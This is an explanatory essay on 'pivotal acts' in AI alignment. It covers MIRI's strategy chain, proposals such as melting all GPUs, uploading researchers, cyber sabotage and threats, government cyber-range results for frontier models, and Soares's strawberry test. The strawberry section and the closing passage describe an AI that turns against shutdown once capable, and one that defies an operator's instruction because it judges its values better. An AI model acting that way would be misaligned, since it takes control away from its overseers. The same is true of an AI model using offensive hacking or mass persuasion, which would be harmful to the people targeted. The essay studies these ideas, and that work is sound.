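# Pivotal acts: decisive tasks for advanced AI, and the prospects for cooperation when alignment is hard

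## The problem a decisive task is meant to solve

A pivotal act, or decisive task, is an action that decisively improves humanity's long-run prospects. The term usually refers to something a project would do with artificial general intelligence (AGI), which is AI that matches or exceeds people across most kinds of intellectual work. The idea comes from AI alignment, the study of how to make an AI system pursue what its developers intend without harmful side effects. Eliezer Yudkowsky and his colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research nonprofit in Berkeley, California, developed it because they expected alignment to be very difficult and thought a misaligned AGI could kill everyone.

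If both expectations are right, one careful developer is not enough. Suppose a laboratory builds the first AGI, takes every precaution and harms nobody. Other laboratories, some of them in a hurry, will soon be able to build one too, and the first laboratory's caution does nothing to stop them. Writers at MIRI use "acute risk period" to mean the time during which someone could destroy the world with AGI soon after learning how to build it. In most of the debate, a pivotal act is anything that ends that period.

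In a September 2021 conversation with the AI researcher Richard Ngo, Yudkowsky said that in the best case they discussed, only a very few actors would have AGI for somewhere between three months and two years. During that time, they could agree not to scale their systems up to a lethal level. Afterward, too many others would have the code, and one of them would scale it up that far. Somebody would therefore have to use the time to do something that would prevent that even after the period ended. Yudkowsky inferred that such an act must require AGI, since otherwise people could do it today, and as far as he could tell, no such act was possible without it. He added that every act he considered strong enough was politically unacceptable at the time, and he used melting all the world's GPUs (the chips that train AI) as a stand-in for the one he had in mind.

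The three months and the two years are his guess, and the argument depends little on them. It requires only that the window be shorter than the time it takes to learn how to align AGI well enough that anyone can build it safely. If alignment took little effort and were easy to copy, latecomers could adopt the leader's methods and nobody would need to stop them. The inference that no unaided act would suffice is weaker, because it rests on a search that found none.

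### What counts as pivotal

Arbital, a website where Yudkowsky and others wrote up alignment concepts, gives the standard definition in its entry *Pivotal act*: "actions that will make a large positive difference a billion years later". The entry also describes a pivotal act more loosely as an event that upsets the gameboard, either by settling a win or by drastically raising the chance of one.

The definition is far too broad if read literally. Almost anything might make some difference in a billion years, and people can usually find a way to connect their favourite project to the fate of the world. Arbital therefore marks the term as guarded, meaning that users should resist stretching it. Its example is a funder who offers grants for "AI safety" and receives a proposal about self-driving trucks and unemployment. The applicant argues that unemployment could slow economic growth, that slower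 growth makes countries more hostile, and that hostile countries will find it harder to avoid an AI arms race. Each step may well be true, but truckers' jobs are one of a great many influences on growth, and growth is one of many influences on peace, so the proposed work would have almost no effect on the risk of an arms race.

By contrast, an AI might scan the brains of fifty researchers and run the copies at 10,000 times normal speed, fast enough to do a century of work in under four days. The copies would still have to solve alignment, and they might fail. Arbital nonetheless counts the event as pivotal, because these would be the only such copies in existence, and having them would replace a rushed research effort with an unhurried one. The best strategy would be quite different after the event.

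A deck of cards illustrates the same point. The aces are superintelligences, red ones good and black ones bad, and the dealer deals until an ace turns up or some other card stops the game. A joker that permanently prevents any ace from appearing matters enormously, though it need not be good. A card that changes the remaining aces from 10% red to 90% red is pivotal even though the game continues. A card that makes the dealer 1% slower is not pivotal, because the same aces remain in the deck. A card that raises the chance of a red ace from 50% to 51% is not pivotal either, though Arbital calls it highly desirable.

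That last verdict is a little odd if "pivotal" measures value, since a one-point improvement in the odds of everybody surviving would be among the best things anyone had ever done. There is also a wide range between one point and eighty, and Arbital treats some cases as borderline, such as a unified world government with powerful monitoring of dangerous technologies. I think the term is best read as a filter for search, though its defenders would put it more charitably.

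Arbital more or less concedes that if researchers could reliably quantify the effect of each intervention, they could compare them directly and drop the category of pivotal acts.

The meaning of "pivotal act" has drifted. *“Pivotal Acts” means something specific*, a LessWrong post, dates the term's Arbital write-up to 2015, though the post's author began hearing the term only in 2020. It spread quickly after MIRI released its 2021 conversations, including Ngo's, and many people seem to have picked it up from context without reading the definition. The post especially criticizes applying the term to anything that delays AGI by a few years or decades. A commenter added that a six-year delay does qualify if some second plan would reliably succeed given six years, but that otherwise it only postpones the same problem.

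"Pivotal" originally covered catastrophes as well as rescues, so an AI wiping out humanity counted as a pivotal event. This made a question like "what is the easiest pivotal act?" nearly useless, because destroying the world looks much easier than saving it. In November 2021, with Yudkowsky's agreement, the Arbital entry adopted the meaning researchers were already using. "Pivotal act" now refers only to good events, "existential catastrophe" to bad ones, and "astronomically significant event" to both. Readers of older texts have to check which sense the writer meant.

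Some people would rather drop the concept. A critic in the same LessWrong discussion objected that it draws an artificial line through a continuous range of actions and encourages people to look for heroics. A heroic team might save a nuclear power plant on a bad day, the critic argued, but most of the plant's safety comes from the many layers of defence that engineers build across the whole system. A defender answered that AGI is a new kind of event, that nothing pushes it towards a good outcome by default, and that little can be inferred about it from general truths about complex systems. They disagree about whether many modest changes can add up to safety, which no definition can settle. The post's author took a middle position, that the all-or-nothing framing may be unnecessary but many plans that sound helpful would not end the acute risk period even if combined.

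### MIRI's backward chain

How would a pivotal act fit into a future that goes well? MIRI (2017) gave its answer in a December fundraising post, under the heading "Strategic background". The method was to begin with the desired outcome, ask for the likeliest way it could come about, and repeat the question until it reached something that people could work on now. The chain has eight steps:

1. **Good long-run outcomes.** Humanity works out what the best future would be, for all sentient beings, and brings it about. MIRI thought that nobody could yet say much about this with confidence, and that anyone who rushed to lock in an answer would probably make catastrophic mistakes.
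2. **A stable period.** To avoid that rush, people need time in which to improve their judgement and solve alignment for fully autonomous systems.
3. **An end to the acute risk period.** Nobody gets an unhurried stretch of time while AGI might cause a catastrophe at any moment, so the danger has to end first.
4. **A risk-mitigating technology.** Some new technology gives people the means to end it.
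5. **Technological development with the help of AGI.** The likeliest way to get such a technology soon enough is to have task-directed AGI, which carries out limited jobs for its operators, automate a fairly small set of concrete science and engineering tasks.
6. **Minimal aligned AGI.** Developers build a system with only the capabilities that those tasks require.
7. **A capable project that understands its system.** A trustworthy, security-minded project leads the field by enough to spend substantial time on safety, and its developers can explain which cognitive problems each part of the system is solving.
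8. **Designs that lend themselves to alignment.** Leading researchers steer early towards kinds of AGI that people can understand and align.

The plan leaves nearly all of the philosophy to the stable period, which begins once nobody can destroy the world with AGI and lasts until humanity knows how to make the long-term future go well. A pivotal act therefore only has to make it safe to wait, without having to deliver a good future or even settle what one would be.

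A project must choose its design early, even though that choice comes last in the chain. MIRI did not expect most approaches to AGI to be alignable after the fact without delays of several years. Yudkowsky later guessed that there would be three months to two years before AGI proliferates. If both estimates are right, a project that picks an opaque design would still be repairing its system when its competitors caught up.

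*Two clarifications about “Strategic Background”*, by Rob Bensinger of MIRI, explains that the list describes what MIRI would be least surprised to see happen if things turn out well. Readers had mistaken it for MIRI's organisational plan, but MIRI was not trying to build AGI. Its research was about which designs to choose, and it hoped the work would put eventual developers in a better position to make that choice.

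Even if each step is the most likely explanation given that things turn out well, the chain as a whole can be unlikely. If each of the seven links between the steps had a 70% chance of being the route that events took, and the links were independent, the chain would describe only about 8% of good futures. (The 70% is illustrative; MIRI gave no numbers.) MIRI called the chain its "mainline" scenario and said that other, less probable paths also deserved some of the world's resources.

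The argument is most open to challenge where it moves from ending the danger to needing a new technology, and from there to AGI. MIRI expected AGI to arrive before any other technology that could end the acute risk period. The list doesn't include a treaty, a regulator or an agreement between states to stop, although MIRI itself later turned to policy. Someone who thinks governments could hold back dangerous AI by ordinary means can accept the first three steps without accepting the rest.

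### Why "minimal", and minimal in what

Some readers misunderstood the phrase "minimal aligned AGI." Some took it as "minimally aligned AGI" and concluded that MIRI wanted developers to do as little alignment work as they could get away with before deploying. Others thought MIRI was offering weak capabilities as a substitute for careful engineering. MIRI added a note to the original post explaining that "minimal" describes the system's capabilities, and that developers should over-engineer the system for safety as well as keep it limited.

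The case for limiting an AI system's capabilities is that each additional one has to be aligned and gives something else a chance to go wrong. If a system can design a particular class of machine and does not need a detailed model of human psychology, its developers have less to get right. Such limits are an extra margin of safety. Bensinger writes in his clarifications that a good plan should still work, or fail safely, if the system turns out much smarter than anyone intended.

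A reader asked whether developers could leave a known flaw unfixed and keep the system too small for the flaw to show. The reply was that a project that has to rely heavily on this with its first AGI is probably in a really bad state. It is better if the system never searches for solutions its operators don't want. A system that searches for them and fails only for lack of hardware becomes dangerous as soon as somebody adds more.

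Another commenter doubted that a "minimal" system could be built. The commenter argued that a person either understands arithmetic and can make a perfect calculator, or doesn't and will make a hopeless one, with nothing in between. If general intelligence is like that, developers won't be able to build only as much of it as a task needs. MIRI's position requires capability to come in degrees, or at least in separable parts.

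### A limited task or the whole of human values

A task-directed AI follows a series of human orders, each of which it can complete with a bounded amount of effort. Arbital's *Task-directed AGI* contrasts it with a "sovereign", an AI that acts on its own in pursuit of long-term goals. The contrast and the term "sovereign" come from the philosopher Nick Bostrom, who calls a task-directed AI a "genie".

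The most ambitious goal anyone has proposed for a sovereign is probably Yudkowsky's coherent extrapolated volition (CEV). Arbital's *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)* describes it roughly as doing what existing people would want if they knew everything the AI knew, could consider all the arguments as fast as it could, and had better self-knowledge and self-control, to the extent that most of them would then agree. Similarly, if a friend asks for orange juice and the refrigerator holds only lemonade, you bring the lemonade because that is what they would have asked for had they seen inside. CEV applies this principle to everyone at once and to much harder questions.

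Arbital says nobody should try to implement CEV with a first AGI. The mission is open-ended, the goal refers back to itself, and even defining a phrase such as "know more" requires difficult choices. If AGI is twenty years away or less, Arbital recommends building a task-directed system that performs "some relatively simple pivotal act", with CEV as a candidate for what to do afterwards.

The limited system should be easier to align for several reasons. It can ask its operators questions before and during a task. It needs only enough power for the task, whereas a sovereign would presumably improve itself without limit. The task also comes to an end. And describing how to do one task safely should be simpler than describing everything that people value, although telling an AI to cure cancer without killing patients or causing other damage is already hard. Arbital describes the reduction in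 difficulty as going from "impossibly difficult" to "insanely difficult".

Paul Christiano, another alignment researcher, argued in the comments on that entry that the gain is smaller than it looks. He suggested that any genie that is safe with human supervision could be altered to consult a human only occasionally and otherwise predict what the human would have said. The altered version would fail catastrophically only if the original would have done so or if it predicted badly. He expected most bad predictions to cause ordinary mistakes, since it takes little understanding of people to predict that they won't order their own deaths. The original genie, by contrast, needs a person involved in every medium-term decision, which soon becomes impractical. Yudkowsky replied that this assumes the hardest part of the problem is already solved. He said that a design that never kills anyone unless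 it makes a factual error would already solve the whole problem in principle, and he did not think Christiano had one.

Yudkowsky was not certain of his view either. He put more than 50% probability on a sovereign being much harder to build than a conservative, low-impact genie. But he also thought it possible that nearly all the difficulty lies in getting an AI to do anything you specify at all, and in keeping it that way as it changes itself. In that case, choosing a modest pivotal act over CEV would save almost no work, since CEV would add perhaps 1%.

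The limited system also has a drawback that engineering can't remove. The operators of a task-directed AGI hold great power every time they use it and decide what to ask for next, whereas the makers of a sovereign are tempted to abuse their power mainly while they are building it. CEV was partly an answer to this temptation, since people who disagree about what is good may still agree on a procedure for finding out, much as two physicists who dispute the mass of the electron can agree to let experiments decide. If rivals could commit in advance to such a procedure, they would have less reason to fight over who performs the pivotal act. But the commitment would have to bind the winner just when it would be hardest to enforce.

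Bostrom described such positions before the term "pivotal act" was in use. His 2014 book *Superintelligence* discusses the decisive strategic advantage, which the EA Forum's *Decisive strategic advantage* defines as enough superiority to achieve complete world domination. In *What is a Singleton?*, Bostrom (2005) had earlier used "singleton" for a world order with a single decision-making agency at the highest level, able to prevent threats to its supremacy and control the major features of its domain. A singleton could be a dictatorship, a democratic world republic or a machine. It could prevent arms races that independent states cannot, and an agency with a large enough lead in AI could create one by keeping everyone else from catching up. A project that performs a pivotal act need not want to rule anything, but if it can stop all others from building AGI for as long as the stable period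 lasts, it has a power close to the kind Bostrom described. He warned that if a singleton goes bad, a whole civilisation goes bad with it, and that trying to create one by force while opponents still have significant power is also dangerous.

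## Tasks that have been proposed as decisive

The best-known published example of a pivotal act is Yudkowsky's, and he says he would not carry it out. Arbital offered another mainly to show how its definition of the term applies, and a critic of the idea listed several of the others. None of these examples is a plan, but they are specific enough to show what an AI would have to be able to do and what its operators would have to get right.

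### Melting every GPU

In the example that Ngo and Yudkowsky discussed in 2021, an AGI designs microscopic machines that copy themselves, work in the open air and do nothing except melt GPUs. Large AI systems need many of these chips, so rival projects would have to stop.

Yudkowsky uses melting the GPUs as a stand-in for an easier act and does not advocate it, so he can tell anyone who is appalled that he isn't planning it. He calls it a mild overestimate of the power needed. If it weren't, melting the GPUs would be the smallest sufficient task, and he could no longer say that he would do something else. He did not tell Ngo what the easier act was, so outsiders can't check that it is easier.

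Melting the chips once would not be enough, since factories could make more. In the version Yudkowsky counts as pivotal, machines stay in place and stop anyone from networking more than one GPU, which would suspend AGI development until somebody chose to allow it again. He applied the same standard when a LessWrong reader asked about a nuclear strike on every chip factory. He said that in a generation people would have rebuilt the factories, or better algorithms would let the surviving computers run an AGI. The reader answered that if AI was going to kill everyone within six months to two years, a ten-year delay would give researchers five to twenty times as long to solve alignment. Any delay is pivotal only if they can finish before it ends.

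The AGI would first have to invent the nanotechnology. Yudkowsky expected the result to resemble the molecular machinery in the engineer Eric Drexler's book *Nanosystems*, with many details changed. In a later conversation, Ngo and Yudkowsky discussed the thinking this would require. The system would have to discard generalisations that had served it well, find new ways to represent the problem, work out which questions to ask, and plan how to answer them. It would have to do so in fields where nobody could give it a billion practice examples, because real tests are expensive and simulated ones even more so. Yudkowsky asked why a system that powerful would fail to notice that the world contains humans, or to notice itself. He thought AlphaFold, DeepMind's program for predicting the shapes of proteins, did only a small part of what was needed, since it cannot invent the concepts it lacks.

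Ngo found this fairly persuasive, although he expected people to get more and more out of narrow systems by using them cleverly. He also wondered how much of the argument's appeal came from a general feeling that intelligence is magic. Yudkowsky could not completely rule out a system that does science by having 10,000 shallow thoughts a minute where a person has one deep thought an hour, but he would be very surprised to see it. If such a system could design the machines, melting the GPUs would require a much less worrying kind of mind than he assumes.

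Even with a working design, the machines would have to search the whole surface of the Earth, avoid harming people or vital infrastructure, and tell forbidden computers from permitted ones. One sceptic asked why building an AI that destroys everything above a certain level of computing power, "except humans, of course", should be much easier than alignment itself. Another pointed out that ordinary processors can do much of the same work as GPUs, and that chip designers could study what the machines look for and design an AI chip that evades them. To prevent this, the operators might have to destroy many more computers, along with the supply chains that depend on them. A defender replied that anyone who controlled such machines could make the extra moves. That is probably true, but the operators would have to align each of those moves too. Yudkowsky accepts much of this criticism, and says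 that releasing the machines would be a far bigger alignment problem than the easiest pivotal act he can see.

Yudkowsky has no good answer to the political problem. A reader expected the nearest government to arrest the team and take its AGI as soon as the team acted. The most realistic scenario Yudkowsky could offer was that the head of a leading laboratory would make an emergency pact with Singapore, but the reader doubted that such a small state could stop larger ones from taking the AGI.

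### Uploading fifty researchers

Arbital's proposal to upload fifty researchers depends on an AI that can build nanotechnology but has been kept by its makers from modelling human minds in any detail. The operators ask it for a device that scans human brains and runs them at high speed with as little error as possible. The AI has to design this device without simulating whole human brains as test cases.

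At 10,000 times normal speed, each upload does about 27 years of thinking in a calendar day and 10,000 years in a calendar year, so the fifty together do 500,000 researcher-years of thinking in a year. If AGI spreads to other developers after only three months, the low end of Yudkowsky's guess, each upload will have had 2,500 years to think.

A much slower machine would also help. At 100 times normal speed, fifty people would do 5,000 researcher-years of work in a calendar year, although three months would give each person only 25 years to think. The work is also serial, so fifty people working for 10,000 years can build on one another's finished results in a way that half a million people working for one year can't. But they would still have the blind spots of a group of only fifty, and nobody knows how a human mind would hold up for that long.

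The speed-up applies only to what happens inside the computer. If an outside adviser takes one minute to answer a question, the uploads wait about a week. An experiment that needs outside computers for thirty days takes more than 800 years of their time. The scheme therefore works best if people can solve alignment mostly by reasoning. If the solution depends on training many large AI systems and seeing what goes wrong, the fifty researchers will spend most of their time waiting.

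The AI that builds the scanner is already dangerous, because it can invent nanotechnology. The restriction on modelling minds has to hold while the AI works on a problem that is entirely about brains. The copies also have to be accurate in ways that are hard to test, since an upload could remember everything and reason well but care about slightly different things. One commenter suggested a gradual approach in which the AI would build a system for scanning living tissue other than brains, and the operators would then use it, without the AI, on increasingly complex animals before trying it on people. The commenter thought this might come too late, after the hardware for dangerous AI existed.

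Brain scanning could also backfire. An older version of Arbital's list of world-changing events included a complete, very detailed scan of a human brain that lets researchers learn the brain's algorithms and soon build an unaligned AI that works the same way. A project that uploads people would produce such scans and would have to keep them from everyone else.

Arbital's version doesn't stop a rival until the researchers have finished and somebody acts on their results. A commenter on LessWrong preferred running thousands of copies of the best thinkers to watch AGI projects around the world and intervene locally before anything dangerous happened. This would destroy much less property than melting every GPU, but it would turn a research group into something like a police force. *Pivotal Acts might Not be What You Think they are*, a LessWrong post, considers a person who ends the danger by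 uploading themselves. Either the upload or an aligned AGI it had built would still have a great deal of control over the world afterwards.

### Making people smarter

An AI might also help raise human intelligence, so that people could solve alignment themselves. Arbital's older list counted this as pivotal only if the best enhanced people were qualitatively and significantly smarter than the smartest unenhanced ones. A gene therapy that raised everyone's IQ to at least 120 was a borderline case. An extremely expensive treatment that added five IQ points, and didn't work reliably in people who were already very bright, did not qualify.

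Raising everyone's IQ to at least 120 is only a borderline case, even though few inventions would do more good. The ranking makes more sense given Yudkowsky's view that a few exceptional people make the scientific discoveries on which everyone else depends. When Ngo asked how much slower science would be if everyone's IQ were 30 points lower, Yudkowsky said he would have no right to be surprised if such a civilisation never reached AGI. Ngo thought it would be a surprising coincidence for humans to be so close to the limit. Yudkowsky replied that humanity is exactly the species that finds science barely possible. If he is right, a modest gain among the best researchers could matter a great deal, and more than a higher average would.

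The AI would need to understand the genetics or the workings of the brain far better than anyone does now. Its operators would have to trust treatments whose side effects might include changes in character and might take years to appear. Treating embryos is too slow for Yudkowsky's window of three months to two years, because the children would still be babies at the end of it. A treatment for adults would have to work very fast.

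The more basic difficulty is that while some enhanced researchers could find a solution to alignment, others could build a dangerous AGI sooner. Enhancement is safer if something else has already stopped AI development. One commenter recommends that order, proposing that people "hit the brakes on AI" and then enhance human intelligence until some later generation is better placed to handle alignment. This plan doesn't require an AGI to begin.

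### Sabotage, persuasion and threats

The AI researcher Andrew Critch listed four more options in *Pivotal act intentions* (2022), which argues that AGI companies should not plan to use any of them. One reason is that the intention alone would make rivals race harder. A project might hack into its competitors' computers and destroy their data, or send out tiny robots to find and destroy AI hardware without directly harming anyone. It might also generate mass-media campaigns to have its competitors closed down by legal means, or demonstrate one of these powers and tell the others to stop "or else".

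Cyber sabotage requires an AI that can break into well-defended systems, but no new physics. The operators would have to be sure that it attacked only AI projects, which is difficult when the same data centres may also serve hospitals and banks. The effect might not last, because competitors would still have their staff, their chips and any copies of their data that the AI missed. They could start again in much less time than the generation Yudkowsky allowed for rebuilding the chip factories.

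A smaller version of the GPU example uses robots to destroy hardware. One proposal, from an argument that Critch set out to refute, is drones carrying small electromagnetic charges. These would require far less new technology than machines that copy themselves, but they would have to reach each site, and many sites would be in countries that shoot down drones.

A media campaign works through voters and legislators, so it can close a laboratory only where they have authority. It requires an AI that is extremely good at changing people's minds, and its operators would have to know that it wasn't also changing theirs. One commenter hoped for an honest version, in which an AI helped humanity to step back voluntarily without deceiving or manipulating anyone, but called this a big ask, though not as big as coherent extrapolated volition (CEV).

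Another proposal in the post about uploading is an article so clear and so widely read that everyone who read it would understand alignment too well to build a misaligned AGI by accident. This is the least alarming proposal on the list because control would stay spread across many people. But nobody can write the article until somebody knows how to align an AGI, and it would not stop a developer who understood the danger and went ahead anyway.

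A project that made threats might never have to destroy anything. Yudkowsky remarked that anyone who could safely melt the world's GPUs could probably also convincingly demonstrate that ability. The project's AI would still have to be as capable as one that carried out the act. Rivals would have to believe the threat, and the project would have to detect any that agreed to stop but continued in secret.

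### Systems that are safe and change nothing

Arbital contrasts these proposals with systems that are easy to make safe. In one of its dialogues, two people keep adding restrictions to an AI they do not trust, until it is an oracle that can only try to prove theorems they have chosen in advance. A machine checks each proof and then discards it, so people learn only that the theorem has a proof. Nobody knows of a theorem for which learning this would stop another laboratory from building an AGI. Somebody could argue that the oracle would help with alignment by advancing mathematics, but that is as strained as the argument about truckers' jobs. MIRI said it would make the oracle a research priority if anyone found a clever way to save the world with it.

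Yudkowsky told Ngo that if proving theorems could save the world, he would drop everything else to work on that, because a superhuman theorem-prover might not need to pursue goals in the outside world. He imagined aliens who would trade an aligned superintelligence for a machine-readable proof of the ABC conjecture, a hard problem in number theory. Then a system that stored a huge number of shallow proof patterns, and had enough computing power to search through them, might be enough. He was also interested in an AI that only interprets data from a particle collider it did not build or run. He thought this would really reduce the danger, but he could not think of a pivotal act that used it.

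Commercial products usually fail as pivotal acts for the same reason. A company that sells voice assistants does not prevent anyone from researching general AI, though some people argue that consumer demand for assistants will lead companies to build those and leave general AI alone. Google Maps is safe and very useful, but it does not stop a developer from building an AGI. Yudkowsky's summary was that if a rock could save the world, "I can build you a very safe rock." Arbital also lists curing cancer and making a billion dollars on the stock market as events that are not pivotal.

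| Task | How it would stop dangerous AI | Capability it needs | What has to go right | Main objection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nanomachines that melt all GPUs | Removes the chips and prevents new clusters | Inventing self-copying nanotechnology | Machines harm nothing else, anywhere on Earth | Yudkowsky himself considers it needlessly hard to align |
| Uploading fifty researchers at 10,000 times speed | Gives them centuries to solve alignment first | Nanotechnology and brain scanning | Accurate copies; an AI that does not model minds | Stops nobody directly; concentrates power |
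| Enhancing human intelligence | Better researchers solve alignment | Deep knowledge of genetics or the brain | Safe treatments that leave people's values intact | Probably slow, and also speeds up AGI research |
| Cyber sabotage | Destroys rivals' data | Breaking into many defended systems | Damage stays within AI projects | Rivals keep their chips and can recover |
| Robots that destroy hardware | Destroys rivals' chips | Finding and reaching every site | No harm to people | States will defend their sites |
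| Mass persuasion | Publics and lawmakers close projects down | Superhuman persuasion | Honesty, including towards the operators | Reaches only as far as the law does |
| Threats | Rivals stop to avoid an attack | A demonstrated power to attack, plus monitoring | Rivals believe it and comply | Secret projects |
| Theorem-proving oracle | It would not | Formal proof | Very little | No known theorem would help |
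| Safe, narrow product | It would not | Varies | Very little | Research on general AI continues |

### How close AI is to any of this

Nobody has run a copy of a human brain on a computer or built anything like the machines in the GPU example. Of the proposed tasks, cyber sabotage has the most direct recent evidence, because governments now test AI systems on simulated networks known as cyber ranges.

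The newest result comes from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that evaluates advanced models, often before their release. In April 2026, it reported that Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview was the first model to complete a simulated attack on a small, weakly defended network. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), published on 1 December, describes a simulated network with stronger defences, whose designers had not deliberately planted a way in. The two OpenAI models solved it without human help in every run that finished, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time.

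Zero Energy imitates the network of a company doing sensitive commercial research, and the models had to gain administrative control of the research part. AISI took five months to design, build and secure it, as The Jakarta Post reported in *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026), and GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest run took a little over five hours. Mathur reports in *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* that GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its runs and GPT-6 Astra in 11 of 11, with one further run lost to an infrastructure fault. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168, against 42.6 hours and $429 for GPT-6 Astra, according to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026).

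AISI has reasons for calling the results "a floor, not a ceiling". The models did original security research during the test, which AISI had not seen on its earlier ranges, and a larger budget or a human guide might have helped them further. But the test was also easier than a real attack in some ways. Help Net Security notes that AISI had switched off the models' safeguards, that no human or AI team was responding to the intrusion, and that one of the usual Windows protections was off. The network was small and had no cloud services or real users. A configuration error also gave the models more access at the start than AISI had intended.

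Peter Haigh, deputy chief technology officer of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, said the results don't prove that AI can reliably break into any hardened organisation today, or that a model could evade a capable security team. But Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities* also reports him saying that the simulated network may be more secure than many real ones.

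In September 2026, OpenAI classified GPT-6 Astra as "Critical" for cyber risk, the first of its models to reach that level. The classification reflects the company's own judgement that the model has passed a danger threshold, and doesn't measure how many real networks the model could disable at once.

A pivotal act would require success on a much larger scale than the AISI test. Even on that one network, twelve successes out of twelve are statistically compatible with a true success rate as low as about 78%. Suppose, for illustration, that the world had a hundred large AI clusters and an attacker had a 95% chance of disabling each. If the outcomes were independent, the attacker would have about a 0.6% chance of disabling all of them, and even at 99% each the chance would be only 37%. Real outcomes would not be independent, because one weakness in widely used software might let the attacker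 into many clusters, and the first alarm would alert every other operator.

Administrative control of some Windows machines also falls far short of making a cluster unusable. The attacker would have to turn access into lasting damage, including at sites with no internet connection, before the operators disconnected their systems. The operators might well have models of similar ability to help defend those systems, given how quickly GPT-6.2 Astra overtook its predecessor. And since the chips would survive, the attacker would have to find and disable every project that restarted until the world learned how to build AGI safely.

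## Copying a strawberry as a test of alignment

Yudkowsky proposes testing alignment with a task that would hurt no one if it went well. The AI has to place two strawberries on a plate, identical down to the cellular level but not the molecular level, and then do nothing else. This task is a substitute for melting the world's GPUs, which nobody can ask an AI to do just to check an alignment method.

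Nate Soares of MIRI explains the purpose of each part of the task in *A central AI alignment problem* (2022). Copying at the level of cells is far beyond current technology, so the system has to be very capable. If it makes the strawberries, its developers have shown that they can direct it towards a goal they chose. If it then stops, it is probably corrigible, meaning that it lets its operators limit it, correct it and shut it down. Soares allows that it might instead stop because it is extremely well aligned with people's intuitive sense of what counts as doing nothing.

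The difficulty comes from combining the parts. In a follow-up post, Soares compares the strawberry task with building an AI that turns as much of the universe as possible into diamond. Succeeding at the diamond task would be a catastrophe, but he considers it the easier engineering problem because the system never has to stop and "diamond" is a simpler concept than "strawberry" or "cellularly identical". He thinks people have "basically no idea how to do" the diamond task either.

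### Why good behaviour in training might not last

Soares uses a story about a fictional laboratory called OpenMind to argue that an AI that follows directions and stops when asked, as modern chatbots do, may not keep doing so as it becomes more capable. OpenMind's AI learns in video games and simulations to pursue goals that the operators describe in English. It lets certain characters remove it from a game, refrains from strip-mining in Minecraft, and answers moral questions as well as it answers any others. The team concludes that alignment was easy. Then the AI becomes general enough to master fields such as physics and bioengineering, a change Soares calls a "sharp left turn". It can now apply its abilities outside the games, where it is no longer willing to be shut down.

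He expects this difference because accurate thinking has a common structure that many kinds of training push a system towards, while nothing comparable pushes it towards the particular goals its developers prefer. A system with almost any goal can also achieve more of it by staying in operation, so the better it reasons, the more reason it has to get around a trained habit of accepting shutdown. He cites human evolution as a precedent. Natural selection favoured apes that left more descendants, yet when their human descendants became able to understand this, they invented condoms rather than starting to eat and have sex for the sake of their genes.

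The evolutionary precedent is open to dispute. One commenter on the post pointed out that humans are far more successful than other apes at passing on their genes, and that noble families spent much of history planning to extend their bloodlines. Another objected that building an AI resembles evolution in some ways and differs in others. Any working alignment method will exploit one of the differences, so the analogy alone can't show which methods will fail.

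The same commenter asked why an AI should learn to pursue goals coherently at about the same time as it learns to do excellent science. The two skills may share a deep structure and still appear at very different times. Matter and energy, for example, are fundamentally the same, but making even a human-sized pile of matter takes far more energy than humanity can produce. Someone before the industrial revolution who knew of this equivalence, and foresaw that people would soon control enormous amounts of energy, might have wrongly concluded that they would soon create enormous amounts of matter. If scientific skill comes much earlier than stubborn pursuit of goals, an AI could copy a strawberry before it had any tendency to resist stopping, and the third part of the task would add almost no difficulty.

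Soares doesn't count a model's good answers to moral questions as much evidence either way. He expects AIs to improve on many measures of alignment before the sharp left turn, which would only give people a false sense of security. He admits this is inconvenient, since anyone sceptical now will probably stay sceptical until it's too late. He could change his mind if people understood intelligence better at a technical level, or if AIs passed certain levels of capability without the turn. He can't specify those levels in advance.

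### Easier than CEV, and about as hard as a pivotal act

Rob Bensinger uses "strawberry alignment" for the ability to have an AGI safely and reliably carry out a task like copying a strawberry, and "CEV alignment" for the ability to have it safely carry out something like coherent extrapolated volition. He considers strawberry alignment vastly easier, mainly because developers have to build fewer specifically human values into the system. But it would also be more brittle, because safety would depend heavily on the operators picking the right tasks and procedures, whereas an AI with CEV alignment would be safe across a much wider range of situations.

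Soares thinks it is silly to look for provable guarantees of safety, and he follows Yudkowsky in calling an AGI "safe" if it has less than a 50% chance of killing more than a billion people. No other industry would be allowed to run that risk. Soares and Yudkowsky think strawberry alignment is hard even by this loose standard.

A critic told Bensinger that companies were racing towards superhuman AI while the general theory of alignment was still crude. The critic wanted researchers to work out CEV and publish it before AGI arrived, so that whoever built AGI first would know what to do. Bensinger said he might support that if he were confident that AGI was more than 200 years away, but he put most of his probability on times like eight or 25 years. He also expected full alignment with human values to require decades of experience with working AGIs, since the early ones would have bugs. The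 critic said the figure of decades was a guess and thought AI itself might help finish the theory.

Bensinger has a strong reply to the optimist. If CEV turns out to be easy, the strawberry task should be easier still, and a project that solves it first can move on to CEV immediately. A pivotal act would only give people the option of waiting, which they could decline. But this reply assumes that solving the strawberry task is a step towards solving CEV. Researchers might learn little about aligning an AI whose task has no limits from a method that depends on keeping the task narrow.

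He considers strawberry alignment the main obstacle to a good outcome, but some project would still have to build the aligned system, deploy it and use it for a pivotal act. If people knew how to achieve strawberry alignment, he thought humanity would have "double-digit odds" of surviving and flourishing. That is a very wide range, and it implies that his estimate without this knowledge was lower. Soares adds that once the limited system has ended the acute risk period, its operators should hand the future over to some process that can reliably work out what to aim for.

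The most useful and least secure part of Bensinger's claim is that the strawberry task resembles a pivotal act in both difficulty and kind. It does resemble the proposal to upload researchers, since both require a machine that can read living tissue in great detail, can take place in a closed building, and end when the machine has done its work. Cyber sabotage is a worse match because network defenders respond to an attack, while copying a strawberry involves no opponent. Melting GPUs is also a worse match, because the machines would have to distinguish permitted from forbidden objects all over the Earth. Only Yudkowsky can compare the strawberry task with his easier act, because he has not disclosed what that act is.

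### Whether a mind could want so little

A commenter on Soares's post argued that an AI might fail the test because it was well aligned. Such an AI would care about people, roughly 155,000 of whom die every day, and other laboratories might be close to building something that would kill everyone else. An AI that could copy a strawberry could presumably help, but it would be told to sit still. If an AI with good values would refuse that instruction, passing the test is not necessary for a good outcome, and researchers may be working on a harder problem than they need to solve.

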